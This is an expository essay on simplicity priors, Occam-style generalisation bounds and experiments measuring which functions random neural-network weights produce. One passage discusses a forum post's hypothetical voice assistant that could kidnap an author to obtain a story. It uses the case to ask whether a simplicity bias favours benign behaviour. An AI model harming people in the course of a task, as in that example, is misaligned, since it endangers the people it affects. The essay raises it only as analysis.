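|---|---|---|
| The majority function exactly | 1 | 2.9 × 10^-39 |
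| At most 1 wrong output | 129 | 3.8 × 10^-37 |
| At most 12 wrong outputs | 2.6 × 10^16 | 7.8 × 10^-23 |
| At most 32 wrong outputs | 2.2 × 10^30 | 6.4 × 10^-9 |
| Correct outputs on 10 named inputs, anything elsewhere | 3.3 × 10^35 | 1 in 1,024 |

If a designer accepts 90 per cent accuracy, about 26 million billion functions meet the target, but the designer will still never see one. Ignoring most of the inputs improves the odds much more than allowing a few errors anywhere.

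Statistical learning theory, the standard mathematical account of when learning from examples works, defines success by an acceptable set of this kind. Sterkenburg and colleagues give the example of a buyer who wants to predict from colour and softness whether a mango at the market is good. The buyer wants a rule with a low probability of misjudging a mango picked at random. Errors about combinations of colour and softness that never appear at the market don't affect this probability, so a rule can be absurdly wrong about them and still be acceptable.

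A simplicity prior gives simpler functions more weight, so a single simple function can account for most of the acceptable set's probability. If the designer's ideal function takes 200 bits to describe but a 10-bit rule is good enough, the acceptable set has a probability of at least 1 in 1,024. The set's probability depends mainly on the description length of its simplest function, unless it contains enough complicated ones to add substantially to the total.

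Giving functions unequal probabilities can also make a set of them much more or much less probable than its size suggests. Suppose a function must output 1 on ten named inputs. Coin tosses produce such a function with probability 1 in 1,024. A seven-input perceptron with random weights does so in at least 1 in 256 settings, because at least that share of settings gives the function "always 1". Now suppose instead that the last five bits are 0, and that across the four combinations of the first two bits the output must be 1 when exactly one of them is 1, and 0 otherwise. One function in 16 meets this requirement, but no perceptron does. The perceptron's total would have to be at most 0 when both bits are 0, and above 0 when either bit alone is 1. Both bits' weights would then be positive, so the total would also be above 0 when both bits are 1, and the output would be 1 instead of the required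 0.

The 1 in 1,024 probability for the 2^90 functions depends on the functions having equal weights. Changing the language can change the probability of a whole set by as large a factor as it can change the probability of one function. A machine built to favor an unacceptable function will make any acceptable set improbable.

### What makes the acceptable set large or small

If the demands are independent, the probability of meeting all of them is the product of the probabilities of meeting each one. Suppose a system must respond to 1,000 different inputs, each with 16 possible responses, 15 of which are acceptable. If it picks each response at random, the probability that all 1,000 are acceptable is (15/16)^1,000, or about 1 in 10^28. Real learners do much better when one rule produces all the responses, because a rule that avoids the bad response on 900 inputs will often avoid it on the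 rest.

The harm an error could do matters as much as the number of demands. A photo-sorting program that mislabels one picture in a hundred is still useful, so its designer can accept any function whose average error is low enough. If a single wrong output could be disastrous, the designer needs a function that is right on every input where the disaster could happen, including inputs that are rare or that nobody has thought of. Such functions may be a tiny fraction of those with low average error, and a test of average error will not distinguish them from the rest.

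The model behind the forum post on simplicity priors sets a demanding standard for what counts as an acceptable agent. It assumes that people use the trained agent to optimise the world heavily, and its purpose is to study how fragile human values are, meaning whether a small error in an agent's values leads to a catastrophe. Someone who expects small errors to have small consequences would use a far larger acceptable set, and could give much better odds of a good outcome while accepting the same prior and training process.

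## How training data raises the odds and what it leaves open

A target with a 100-bit description has no realistic chance of turning up in a single random draw. Yet training on a modest set of examples often produces something close to the intended function. The examples rule out functions that give wrong answers on them, and a few thousand can make up for an extremely low prior probability. But the data may leave the prior odds unchanged between two functions that differ only on inputs unlike the examples.

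### From prior to posterior

Suppose the training data S contain no errors, so every label is the target function's own output. Let P(S) be the combined prior probability of all the functions that fit the data. A function f that fits has the posterior

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S).

Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, derives this from Bayes' rule by giving the data a probability of 1 under every function that fits them and 0 under all others.

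The data therefore multiply the target's probability by 1/P(S), which was 2^64 in the earlier example of 128 coin tosses with 64 outputs revealed. Because the target always fits the data, P(S) is at least P(f), and the two are equal only when the data have ruled out every other function.

How much one example helps depends on how much of the prior probability of the remaining functions it rules out. To raise a target's probability from 2^-100 to one half, the data have to reduce the combined prior probability of all the functions that still fit to 2^-99. If each new example rules out half of what remains, this takes 99 examples. If each rules out only 1 per cent, it takes 69 examples to halve the total once.

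### Guess-and-check

Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024), in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*, treat guess-and-check as rejection sampling, a standard way of drawing from a restricted distribution. This explains why drawing random weights until they fit the training data gives exact samples from the posterior. Each draw yields f with probability P(f) and some fitting function with probability P(S). The draws are independent, so the first successful draw yields f with probability P(f)/P(S). The expected number of draws is 1/P(S).

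This is also the factor by which the data raised the target's probability, so under guess-and-check any improvement in the odds requires proportionally more searching. If the data eliminate everything except a target with a prior of 2^-100, the search takes 2^100 draws on average, as many as it would take to draw the target with no data. The benefit of the data is that the designer can recognise the target when it turns up without already having a program for it.

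A random network will almost never match real-valued outputs exactly, so researchers accept one that comes close. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) reports a test on three student models, which are networks that learn from the outputs of a teacher network. The test accepted a network if its average squared error was 0.01 or less, and repeated the search 1,000 times for each training set size. The paper's theorem gives an upper bound of 22 on the number of examples needed for each student model.

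Gradient descent fits the training data with far less searching than random sampling does, but Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) find in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* that the two do not always generalise in the same way.

### The Occam bound

The posterior gives the probability of each function but not its error rate, which is the probability of a wrong answer on a new input from the same source as the training examples. The Occam bound puts an upper limit on the error rate of any function that fits the data.

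A function with an error rate of ε gets one random example right with probability 1 − ε and m independent examples right with probability (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(-εm). A function that is wrong 1 per cent of the time has about 1 chance in 23,000 of fitting 1,000 examples.

Any one bad function is therefore unlikely to fit the data, but a learner chooses among many functions, and some bad ones may fit by luck. Karlin (2017), in *Algorithms and Uncertainty*, handles this with the union bound, the rule that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. With N functions, the chance that at least one with an error rate of ε or more fits the data is at most N × e^(-εm). *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) adds that keeping N small amounts to requiring short descriptions, since log₂ N bits (rounded up) can specify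 any one of N functions.

This doesn't work if N is infinite. *Machine Learning. The Science of Selection under Uncertainty* (2025) describes the way around the problem as a budget. The designer accepts a total chance of failure δ and shares it out unevenly, giving each function f a share of δ × P(f). The shares add up to at most δ, because the prior probabilities add up to at most 1. A function with error rate ε stays within its share if e^(-εm) is no greater than δ × P(f), and solving for ε gives the bound. With probability at least 1 − δ, every function f that fits m independent examples satisfies

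error rate of f ≤ (ln(1/P(f)) + ln(1/δ)) / m,

where ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose the target has a prior of 2^-100, and the designer wants an error rate of at most 1 per cent with 99 per cent confidence. Then ln(1/P(f)) is 100 × ln 2, or about 69.3, and ln(1/δ) is ln 100, or about 4.6. Their sum is 73.9, and dividing it by the error rate of 0.01 gives about 7,400 examples. Each further bit of description length doubles the expected number of blind draws but adds only about 69 examples.

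| Target's description length (prior 2^-length) | Expected draws with no data | Examples for 1% error at 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 10 bits | 1,024 | 1,150 |
| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 7,400 |
| 1,000 bits | 1.1 × 10^301 | 69,800 |
| 1,000,000 bits | about 10^301,030 | 69 million |

Cutting the chance of failure from 1 in 100 to 1 in a million raises the number of examples needed only from 7,400 to about 8,300. Allowing mistakes in training raises it much more. *PAC-Bayesian Stochastic Model Selection* (McAllester, 2003) gives a version of the guarantee for functions that get some of the training examples wrong. With the same prior and a 1 in 100 chance of failure, it takes about 370,000 examples to guarantee that the true error rate is within one percentage point of the rate in training.

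Learning the target in this sense means finding any function that is wrong on at most 1 per cent of inputs like the training examples. A learner that always returns the most probable function that fits the examples may not return the target. But the function it returns is at least as probable as the target, so the bound still guarantees an error rate of at most 1 per cent.

A learner that draws at random from the posterior needs slightly more data. Buzaglo and colleagues observe that guess-and-check tries at most about 1/P(f) functions before reaching one as good as the target, so it effectively chooses from a collection of that size. By their formula, a single draw from the posterior needs about 8,500 examples for the same guarantee. With about 10,100 examples, there is a 99 per cent chance that functions with an error rate of 1 per cent or more make up less than 1 per cent of the posterior.

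The argument that most functions that fit the data are bad fails here because it gives every function equal weight. A function of 20 bits has 1,048,576 possible inputs, so 10,100 examples leave more than a million outputs undetermined, and nearly all the functions that fit the examples are wrong on about half of the unseen inputs. But if the prior gives the target a probability of 2^-100, then after the examples nearly all the probability is on functions that are right at least 99 per cent of the time.

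Mingard and colleagues tested a related prediction on functions of seven bits, using 100 of the 128 inputs for training. Their learner chose uniformly among the functions that fit the training data and fell below a complexity limit. When the limit was lower than the target's complexity, the learner usually could not fit the data. Its error was lowest when the limit matched the target's complexity, and the error rose linearly as the limit increased further. The bound for a finite collection also rises linearly, because the logarithm of the number of functions grows in proportion to the limit.

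### What the bound depends on

The prior in the bound can be any probability distribution over functions, correct or not, as long as it is fixed before the training examples are seen. Langford (2005), in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*, puts the word "prior" in quotation marks for this reason. McAllester's guarantee also holds whether or not the prior is correct, but he recommends putting knowledge of the subject into it. If all the functions with high prior probability fit badly, the guarantee for the ones that do fit is weak.

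The functions don't have to be short, either. *"Occam"-style Bounds for Long Programs* numbers all possible rules and considers only those whose number is a prime no greater than n, where n is also the number of examples. Most of these numbers are enormous, so most of the rules are long programs. But there are only about n / ln n of them, and the chance that at least one rule with an error rate of q or more fits all the examples is at most n(1 − q)^n / ln n, which soon becomes negligible as n grows. An equally sparse random set of rules would work just as well. A function that fits is reliable because it was one of few candidates or had a large share of the prior, and brevity matters only as a way to meet one of these conditions.

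Louis gives a related bound for a function drawn from the posterior, using roughly the same formula with P(S) in place of P(f). For a given number of examples, the error bound rises with the length of the guess-and-check search. If a random network fits 1,000 examples once in a million draws, the error bound is about 1.8 per cent at 99 per cent confidence. A learner that fills in columns by coin toss fits m examples once in 2^m draws, so its error bound is above 69 per cent however many examples there are, which is worse than guessing. The proof covers exact sampling from the posterior. Applying it to networks trained by gradient descent requires assuming that they behave like such samples.

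Having enough examples doesn't guarantee that a function fitting them can be found. A program of 20 symbols from a 10-symbol alphabet is one of 10^20 candidates. About 5,100 examples are enough for the Occam bound, but checking every candidate is infeasible. *LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2025) shows that gradient descent can fail for a different reason, which is that it can need far more examples than the bound does. The paper considers rules that output the parity of a hidden selection of k input bits. Each rule has a short program, so few examples are enough for the Occam bound. But the paper proves that, for a simplified form of gradient descent with limited numerical precision, the number of fresh examples must grow at least as fast as the square root of the number of possible selections, which becomes enormous for long inputs.

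### Inputs of another kind

Langford's bounds assume that the examples are drawn independently from one fixed source, and they limit the error rate only on new inputs from that source. He calls independence the "only unverifiable assumption" behind them. Karlin's notes make the same point about a guarantee that seems at first to assume nothing about where the data come from. The guarantee needs no such assumption because the function is tested on the same kind of inputs it was trained on.

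The majority function and "copy the first bit" agree on 84 inputs and disagree on the other 44. If a training program draws examples only from the 84, the bound soon guarantees, correctly, that both rules have a low error rate on inputs from that source. One of the two rules is still wrong on all 44 inputs outside it.

Since P(S) is the same for every function, it cancels when we compare two functions f and g that both fit:

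P(f | S) / P(g | S) = P(f) / P(g).

If f was a thousand times as probable as g before training, it still is afterwards. When the two differ on an input the data do not cover, the prior determines which answer a learner is more likely to give.

Whether this is good or bad for the designer depends on the rivals, meaning the other functions that fit the data. Suppose an idealised prior in which every extra bit of description exactly halves a function's probability. If there are N rivals and each takes k more bits to describe than the target, each has 2^-k of the target's probability. Together they have N × 2^-k of it, so they outweigh the target only if N is greater than 2^k. The following three cases illustrate this formula with figures that do not come from any study.

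### When the intended function is the simplest that fits

Suppose the designer reveals 64 of the majority function's outputs, and no simpler function fits them. Every other function that fits them is the majority function with exceptions among the 64 unseen inputs. There are 2^64 − 1 such functions, or about 1.8 × 10^19.

A program for a rival can consist of the majority program, a b-bit instruction meaning "except in these cases", and a self-delimiting list of the exceptions. By the Kraft inequality, the weights of all possible lists add up to at most 1. All the rivals together therefore weigh at most 2^-b times as much as the majority function, unless some of them have much shorter descriptions of another kind. With b = 5 this bound is 1/32, and the majority function keeps about 97 per cent of the posterior.

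Counting the functions that fit the data gives the wrong odds here. Only one of the 1.8 × 10^19 is correct on every input, but about 32 in 33 draws from the posterior produce it. More unseen inputs would add more incorrect functions without changing the 3 per cent chance of drawing one, because the lists of exceptions would get longer on average and their weights would still add up to no more than 1.

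The result depends on b, which depends on the language. If an exception takes only a single bit to describe, the rivals' share of the posterior can be as high as a third. The same difficulty arises in the forum post *Bias towards simple functions; application to alignment?*, which imagines asking a future voice assistant for a story. The assistant could either copy one from the internet or kidnap an author and force them to write one. The post predicts that a trained network would favour copying, because the instructions for it are much shorter, but concedes that this claim tends to break down on close inspection. In a language where "tell me a story" is a complete instruction, it could lead to either action. The prediction is plausible if kidnapping needs extra machinery inside the network, but the length of an English description cannot establish that it does.

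### When the data leave out some details

Suppose a bank wants a program that sorts loan applications by its house rules. Twenty of these rules are yes-or-no conventions about unusual types of application that never appear in the training data. If the conventions are arbitrary, with no principle connecting them, writing them down takes 20 bits.

All 2^20 ways to set the 20 conventions fit the data, and they would still fit after a million more ordinary applications. Nearly all have about the same description length, so k is close to zero and no simplicity penalty offsets the number of rivals. The bank's own version gets about 1/2^20 of the posterior, or one in a million. In general, if the intended behaviour needs d bits that the data do not supply, it is one of about 2^d equally simple candidates, and the counting argument is sound.

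The bank's odds could be better for two reasons. First, it might not need every convention to be right. If it can tolerate up to five wrong conventions out of twenty, 21,700 of the settings are acceptable, or about 2 per cent. Second, the conventions might be less arbitrary than they look. If they all follow from a principle that the ordinary applications already reveal, far fewer than 20 bits are missing, and the intended program may even be the simplest one that fits.

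The weights are only approximately equal. A program that answers "no" to all 20 unusual types needs far fewer than 20 bits for its conventions, so it gets more than an equal share, and the arbitrary settings get slightly less.

### When a simpler proxy also fits

A proxy is a rule that gives the intended answers in training but differs from the intended rule elsewhere. "Copy the first bit" is a proxy for the majority function if training uses only the 84 inputs where they agree. If the proxy's program is e bits shorter than the intended rule's, the posterior favours the proxy by 2^e to 1. With e = 10, the odds are 1,024 to 1.

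A single rival is enough to leave the majority function with less than 0.1 per cent of the posterior. Removing all the other wrong functions would barely change the odds, so their vast number does not explain the result. If the majority function's program were 10 bits shorter than the rival's instead, the same formula would favour the majority function by 1,024 to 1.

Experimenters have found trained networks that rely on proxies of this kind. Such proxies can be much easier to rule out than a million equally simple alternatives. One correctly labelled example from the other 44 inputs gives "copy the first bit" a posterior of zero, however large e is. The designer of the majority function may therefore need only one good example, provided they realise that the proxy exists, whereas the bank needs an answer for each of its 20 conventions.

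### Deliberate control

When chance is very unlikely to produce the intended function, a designer has to deliberately supply the bits of information that the prior and the existing data leave undetermined. These can come from more data, the architecture, the starting point of training, or selection among trained systems.

Training data are the most direct source of information about the target program. Twenty examples, one for each unusual type of application, single out the bank's program from a million alternatives. The bank has to pick these examples on purpose. If a given type makes up one application in 100,000, a random sample of 7,400 applications has a 93 per cent chance of containing none. The examples worth collecting are the ones on which the leading candidates disagree, and someone has to know the right answers.

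An architecture can supply bits of information about the target by making some functions impossible or much less likely. Suppose a learner receives only the number of ones among the seven input bits. There are eight possible totals, so it can compute 2^8 = 256 functions instead of 2^128, and "copy the first bit" is not one of them. The 84 training inputs include every total from zero to seven, so they now determine the majority function on all 128 inputs, even though they could not separate the two rules before. The designer supplied the missing information by deciding that the order of the bits doesn't matter. If that decision were wrong, no amount of data could correct it.

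Smaller changes to an architecture shift the prior without excluding any function. Buzaglo and colleagues compare two kinds of network that are larger than their task requires. In an ordinary network, switching off an unneeded unit means setting all of its outgoing weights to zero. If each unit also has a scaling parameter, setting that one number to zero is enough. More weight settings then compute the same function as a smaller network, so random weights produce that function more often.

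The starting point matters because training can begin with a system that has already learned something. Singhal and colleagues used a pretrained large language model (LLM) to propose short programs in place of a blind search. Without adjusting the model's weights, they showed it labelled examples, ran each program, and kept the one with the fewest errors on a separate set of examples. With 200 labelled examples, this method often recovered the exact rule in tasks such as parity and testing whether a number is prime. In one run on prime numbers, the proposals began with simple rules about digits, moved on to remainders after division, and ended with a standard primality test that matched every label. When the researchers used gradient descent to train transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, the transformers often fitted the same training data but failed on longer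 inputs.

A blind search would have had to find each rule among an enormous number of programs. The language model made the right programs far more probable, presumably because its training text included primality tests and similar rules. Earlier data had supplied most of the missing bits. This suggests a pretrained model will help most with rules people have already written down, and less with the bank's 20 arbitrary conventions.

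Selection means training many systems and keeping one that passes a test. It is guess-and-check applied to finished systems, and it takes just as many attempts. If "copy the first bit" is 1,024 times as probable as the majority function under the posterior, and each run is an independent draw from it, a designer must train about 1,025 networks on average to get one that computes the majority function. Getting the bank's program this way would take about a million runs, whereas 20 well-chosen examples would have achieved the same result. The test must also include inputs on which the candidates differ.

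## Which functions random network weights produce

The odds for the majority function and the bank's loan program assume a prior that halves a function's probability with each extra bit of description. A real network's prior depends on its architecture and the distribution of its random weights. For a small network, researchers can estimate this prior by drawing weights repeatedly and counting how often each function appears.

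### Counting functions

In 2018, Valle Pérez and colleagues drew up to 10^10 sets of random weights for their network of seven inputs and 2,001 parameters, and recorded the 128 outputs that each set produced. Some functions appeared many times, and their frequencies varied over as many orders of magnitude as a sample of that size can show. The network can compute almost all of the 2^128 functions, and if it produced them all equally often, the chance of even one repeat in 10^10 draws would be about 1 in 7 × 10^18. Drawing the weights from bell-shaped or uniform distributions, with several different spreads, made very little difference to the overall frequency curve.

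In a sample of 10^8 draws, every function with a high probability was also simple, as measured by Lempel-Ziv complexity, which comes from a family of file-compression methods. A program scans the function's column of outputs from the top and starts a new chunk whenever it meets a stretch that it cannot copy from earlier in the column. More chunks mean higher complexity. A column of 128 ones needs very few chunks, while a typical column of coin tosses needs many. Other measures, such as the size of the smallest Boolean expression for the function, gave similar results, although they detected different regularities.

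Counting repeats is impossible for larger networks, because no function comes up twice. Valle Pérez and colleagues therefore used a mathematical approximation to estimate the probabilities for a four-layer network labelling 1,000 photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. Here they measured complexity by how densely the boundaries between categories run among the photographs. The more probable labellings were again simpler.

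### The exponent a

Valle Pérez and colleagues compared their counts with a bound from algorithmic information theory:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b).

Here K(f) is a computable substitute for description length, such as Lempel-Ziv complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on the function. Later work often drops b and writes P(f) ≲ 2^(−aK(f)). The constant a determines how steeply the bound falls as complexity increases. Halving the bound takes one extra bit of complexity if a is 1 and two if a is 0.5.

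The number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit. If probabilities follow the formula closely, all the functions of complexity K together have a probability proportional to

2^K × 2^(−aK) = 2^((1 − a)K).

When a = 1, the number of functions grows with complexity as fast as their individual probabilities shrink, so a random draw is equally likely to have any complexity. When a is below 1, the number grows faster and most draws are complex. When a is above 1, the probabilities shrink faster and most draws are very simple.

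The table shows how sharp this change is. It assumes that there are exactly 2^K functions at each complexity K from 1 to 127, for a total of 2^128 − 2, and that probabilities follow the formula exactly.

| Exponent a | Draws with complexity 20 or less | Draws with complexity above 100 | One named function of complexity 20 | One named function of complexity 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (coin tosses) | 6.2 × 10^-33 | nearly all | 2.9 × 10^-39 | 2.9 × 10^-39 |
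| 0.5 | 7.8 × 10^-17 | 99.99% | 2.2 × 10^-23 | 2.0 × 10^-35 |
| 0.9 | 0.045% | 85% | 3.8 × 10^-11 | 8.1 × 10^-33 |
| 1 | 16% | 21% | 7.5 × 10^-9 | 6.2 × 10^-33 |
| 1.1 | 75% | 0.08% | 1.7 × 10^-8 | 5.5 × 10^-35 |

Lowering the exponent a from 1 to 0.9 makes simple draws about 350 times rarer. But one particular function of complexity 100 has negligible probability in every row, so changing the exponent doesn't help someone who needs that function.

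The value of *a* also depends on the units of complexity. Doubling every function's complexity value would halve *a*, even with the same network. Comparing *a* with 1 makes sense only if the number of functions doubles with each additional unit of complexity.

### Ordered and chaotic networks

The 2018 experiments showed that a network was biased towards simple functions and that it generalised well when the target was simple. They couldn't show that the bias explained the good generalisation, because there was no way to weaken the bias and see what happened. The network's units used the ReLU rule, which passes on a positive total unchanged and replaces a negative one with zero. With this rule, the bias hardly depends on the spread of the weights.

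Mingard and colleagues varied the bias using a network with seven inputs and ten layers of 40 tanh units, which squeeze every total into the range from −1 to 1. They drew the weights from a bell-shaped distribution and varied its spread, σw, from 1 to 8. When σw is small, two inputs that differ in one bit produce signals that stay similar from layer to layer. Physicists call this the ordered regime. When σw is large, a small difference grows at each layer, so after ten layers the network's signals for the two inputs may be as different as if the inputs had nothing in common. In this chaotic regime, the columns look much more like coin tosses.

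To measure the prior, Mingard and colleagues drew 10^8 sets of weights at each spread σw. At σw = 1, the resulting functions were distributed almost evenly over the range of complexities, as the formula predicts for a = 1. At σw = 8, nearly all of them were complex. Mingard's Oxford doctoral thesis, *Generalisation & Optimisation in Neural Networks* (2025), therefore gives a = 1 in the ordered regime and a < 1 in the chaotic regime. Mingard also finds that the prior of a chaotic tanh network becomes uniform in the limit of infinite depth.

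The network with σw = 8 is still biased towards simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that its simplest functions are about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the average function's probability is 2^-128, so each of the simplest functions has a probability of only about 3 × 10^-14, and complex functions outnumber them by a factor much larger than 10^25.

They then trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, using a variant of stochastic gradient descent and 1,000 random starting points for each target. They stopped each run as soon as the network got all 64 answers right, and recorded the function it computed on all 128 inputs. The frequencies of these functions estimate the posterior that training produces. With σw = 1, the most common function was typically simpler than the target, while with σw = 8 the learned functions were typically more complex.

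On simple targets, the network with the weaker bias made far more errors on the other 64 inputs. Its disadvantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and both networks did badly on very complex targets. We would expect this pattern if the bias caused the difference, because a preference for simple functions helps only when the target is simple. Averaged over all 2^128 possible targets, neither network can do better than random guessing.

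Mingard and colleagues also ran their test with a complexity limit on these networks. Raising the limit above the target's complexity had increased the error of the learner that chooses uniformly, but it barely changed the error of the network with σw = 1, because this network rarely picked the complicated functions the higher limit allowed. In 10^4 samples, this network found no solutions with a complexity above about 70, and the network with σw = 8 found none below about 70.

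Changing the spread of the weights in this experiment also changes where training starts, so the worse results could come partly from the path of gradient descent rather than from the prior. Mingard and colleagues partly answer this objection by predicting the results without modelling the path. For each complexity, they took the five most accurate functions, averaged their chances of fitting the training examples, and multiplied the average by the share of random draws with that complexity. The resulting distribution captured the main features of what the trained networks had learned, for both spreads and for several sizes of training set. Training therefore seems to follow the prior fairly closely in this small system, but whether it does so in other networks needs to be tested separately.

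Mingard and colleagues also trained networks on 1,000 handwritten digits from MNIST and 5,000 photographs from CIFAR-10. Larger spreads and more layers increased the error. Random draws for the digits became more complex when σw rose from 1 to 2. Replacing a quarter or a half of the digit labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex, reduced the more strongly biased network's advantage. These results resemble the seven-bit ones, but the image networks were too large for the same calculation, so the explanation is inferred from the resemblance. Mingard and colleagues think much of the recent progress in systems such as GPT-4 probably comes from biases that the training method adds to the one present in random weights.

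### Zipf's law

A different way to describe the prior needs no measure of complexity. List the functions from the most to the least probable and call a function's place in the list its rank. Valle Pérez and colleagues found that the probability of the function at rank r was close to

P(r) = 1/(r × ln N),

where N is the total number of functions. The second function on the list is half as probable as the first, and the tenth is a tenth as probable. This pattern is known as Zipf's law, and it also roughly describes how often the words of a language occur. Mingard reports the same pattern, with probability proportional to 1/rank, as a general one for the priors of neural networks.

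For the functions of seven bits, N is 2^128 and ln N is about 88.7. The formula then gives the following figures.

| Rank | Probability of the function at that rank | Combined probability of all functions up to that rank |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 × 10^-2 | 1% |
| 1,000 | 1.1 × 10^-5 | 8% |
| 1 million | 1.1 × 10^-8 | 16% |
| 1 billion | 1.1 × 10^-11 | 24% |
| 2^64 (1.8 × 10^19) | 6.1 × 10^-22 | 50% |
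| 2^128 (3.4 × 10^38) | 3.3 × 10^-41 | 100% |

The millionth function on the list has about 4 × 10^30 times the average probability, and only one in 3 × 10^32 functions ranks above it. Yet a random draw produces it only about once in 90 million attempts. The prior strongly favors simple functions, but half of all draws still land beyond rank 2^64, on functions that each have a probability below 10^-21 and are almost certain never to be drawn again.

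Zipf's law is closely related to the case a = 1. Under this law, the functions between rank 2^k and rank 2^(k+1) together have about 1/128 of the probability for every k, and it takes about k bits to specify one of them. So if rank follows complexity, the probability is spread evenly over all complexities, as in the network with σw = 1.

The lower half of the table is extrapolated. According to the formula, each function ranked beyond about 10^8 should appear less than once on average in a sample of 10^10 draws, so the sample can't measure their individual probabilities. These functions hold nearly four fifths of the total probability. The formula has some indirect support, because its constant depends on the total number of functions and it matched the measured frequencies without any adjustment. The frequent functions therefore leave about the right amount of probability for the rest, but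 the match doesn't show how that probability is divided among them.

Mingard argues in the thesis that a prior of this shape is necessary for efficient learning. If probability falls more slowly with rank, the generalisation error cannot reach zero, and if it falls faster, the learner underfits many targets by choosing functions that are too simple. The shape can't be sufficient, though, because Zipf's law doesn't determine which functions are most probable. A network whose most probable functions were useless for the task could follow the law equally well.

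### A bound in one direction

The inequality P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b) is an upper limit on probability, so it implies that probable functions are simple but allows some simple functions to be improbable.

The upper limit can be derived simply by ranking functions by probability. Given enough time, a program containing a description of the network and the distribution of its weights could estimate the probability of every function and list the functions from most to least probable. At most 2^30 functions can have a probability of 2^-30 or more, since the total would otherwise exceed 1. Any such function is therefore among the first 2^30 on the list, and 30 bits are enough to give its position. The position and the listing program together describe the function, so its description length is at most 30 bits plus the length of the program.

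The limit holds for any process with a short description, including coin tosses, which favour no function. Valle Pérez and colleagues acknowledge that the theory does not prove that a network is biased. It predicts what any bias would look like, and the evidence that the bias exists comes from counting how often random weights produce each function.

The argument sets only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a function with a short description can still be among the least likely. In the chaotic network, even the simplest functions have a probability of about 3 × 10^-14, although their upper limit is close to 1. A perceptron cannot compute parity under any setting of its weights, so parity has zero probability there despite its short description.

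Parity can also be improbable for networks that are able to compute it. Mingard's thesis studies a simplified network whose possible architectures correspond one to one with expressions in disjunctive normal form, which are lists of conditions joined by "or", such as "the first two bits are 1, or the last bit is 0". The prior of this network falls exponentially with the length of the shortest such expression. A one-line program computes the parity of seven bits, but the shortest expression has 64 conditions, one for every input with an odd number of ones, and each must specify all seven bits. By this measure parity is about as complicated as a function can be, and Mingard devotes an appendix to why it generalises badly. The network consistently favours simple functions, but a function with a short program may not be simple by the network's measure, which is an example of the philosophers'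 worry about the choice of language.

In the other direction, Valle Pérez and colleagues report a theoretical result that a random draw will usually produce a function whose probability is close to the limit on a logarithmic scale. A great many simple functions could still have probabilities far below the limit, because random draws would seldom produce them, so they would have little effect on what is typical.

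Because of this gap, a designer who wants a simple function cannot conclude from the upper limit that a network is likely to learn it, and has to test whether that kind of function is simple for that kind of network. But the upper limit is enough to show that random weights are very unlikely to produce a particular complicated function. If the target takes 1,000 bits to describe and the network and its weight distribution take 100, random weights produce the target with a probability of at most about 2^-900.

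### Small weights and short programs

The experiments above concern networks that compute functions of a few bits or label a fixed set of images. A recent theoretical paper, *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026), covers networks that can run any program. It relates a function's description length to the network's weight norm, which is the sum of the sizes of the weights, each raised to a fixed power such as the square. Engineers often push this norm down with weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step of training.

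Musat considers looped transformers, which apply the same layer again and again and gain an extra slot of memory on each pass. The weights have limited precision, so each is a whole multiple of some smallest step. Measure the norm in units of that step raised to the same power, and call the smallest norm with which such a network can compute f its minimum norm. Musat proves that

minimum norm of f ≈ K(f) / log₂ K(f),

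where the ratio of the two sides approaches 1 as K(f) grows without limit.

The proof converts between networks and programs. The program for a network consists of a list of the network's non-zero weights and a fixed routine that simulates the network. Most of the program's length records where each weight goes. If there are 1,024 non-zero weights, one can discard the units that have none and list the rest row by row, so that each weight needs a column address of about 10 bits. In general, N non-zero weights take about N × log₂ N bits. Conversely, a network can store a program in the pattern of its zero and non-zero weights. Each non-zero weight in the pattern stores about log₂ N bits of the program, so a program of K bits needs about K/log₂ K of them. The network also needs weights to read the pattern and run the program. Their number grows with the program's length, but for long programs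 they are few compared with the weights that store the program.

For a program of a million bits, the formula gives about 50,000 weights of the smallest size, but it becomes accurate only slowly as programs get longer. Musat's construction uses about 375,000 weights to store a million-bit program, and at a trillion bits it still uses about twice as many as the formula gives.

The theorem implies that if training with the right strength of weight decay found the best possible trade-off between fitting the data and keeping the norm small, the resulting function would, for complex enough tasks, compress the data about as well as the most probable function under a prior of 2^-K(f). Musat does not analyse whether gradient descent would find this optimum. The theorem also does not cover ordinary networks, which do not loop. In Mingard's related result for the simplified network, the minimum norm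 corresponds to the length of the shortest expression in disjunctive normal form, so the kind of simplicity that small weights favour depends on the architecture.

The result also does not show that random weights follow a simplicity prior, and Musat's analysis of that question is mostly negative. Suppose we draw every weight independently from the same distribution and let the network grow. If the expected number of non-zero weights grows without limit, the chance of a small-norm network falls to zero. If the expected number stays finite, almost every network is so sparse that it never outputs anything. Musat leaves open whether the first case could still produce a sensible prior over programs in some other way.

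Skipping random weights and making a function, say, 1,000 times less probable for each extra unit of the norm would not give a valid probability distribution. Because of the logarithm in the theorem, the norm grows more slowly than description length, so the penalty per bit weakens as functions get longer. The exponent a would be about 1 for functions of 1,000 bits but only about 0.5 for functions of a million bits. When a is below 1, the number of functions grows faster with length than the weight of each one shrinks. The combined weight of the complex functions would therefore grow without limit, and no rescaling could make the probabilities sum to one.

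### The chance of drawing a trained network

Random weights produce a working language model too rarely to estimate the probability by counting successes. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, start from a trained model instead. They find the region around its weights where its behaviour stays nearly the same, then estimate the probability that a random draw lands in that region.

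Their main example is Pythia 31M, a small language model with about 31 million weights. They count a change as noticeable when the model's predicted probabilities for the next word or word fragment differ from the original's by more than 0.01 nats on average. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.) They estimate that random initial weights have about a 1 in 10^360,000,000 chance of falling within the region. They compare this to correctly guessing one particular atom in the observable universe 4.5 million times in a row.

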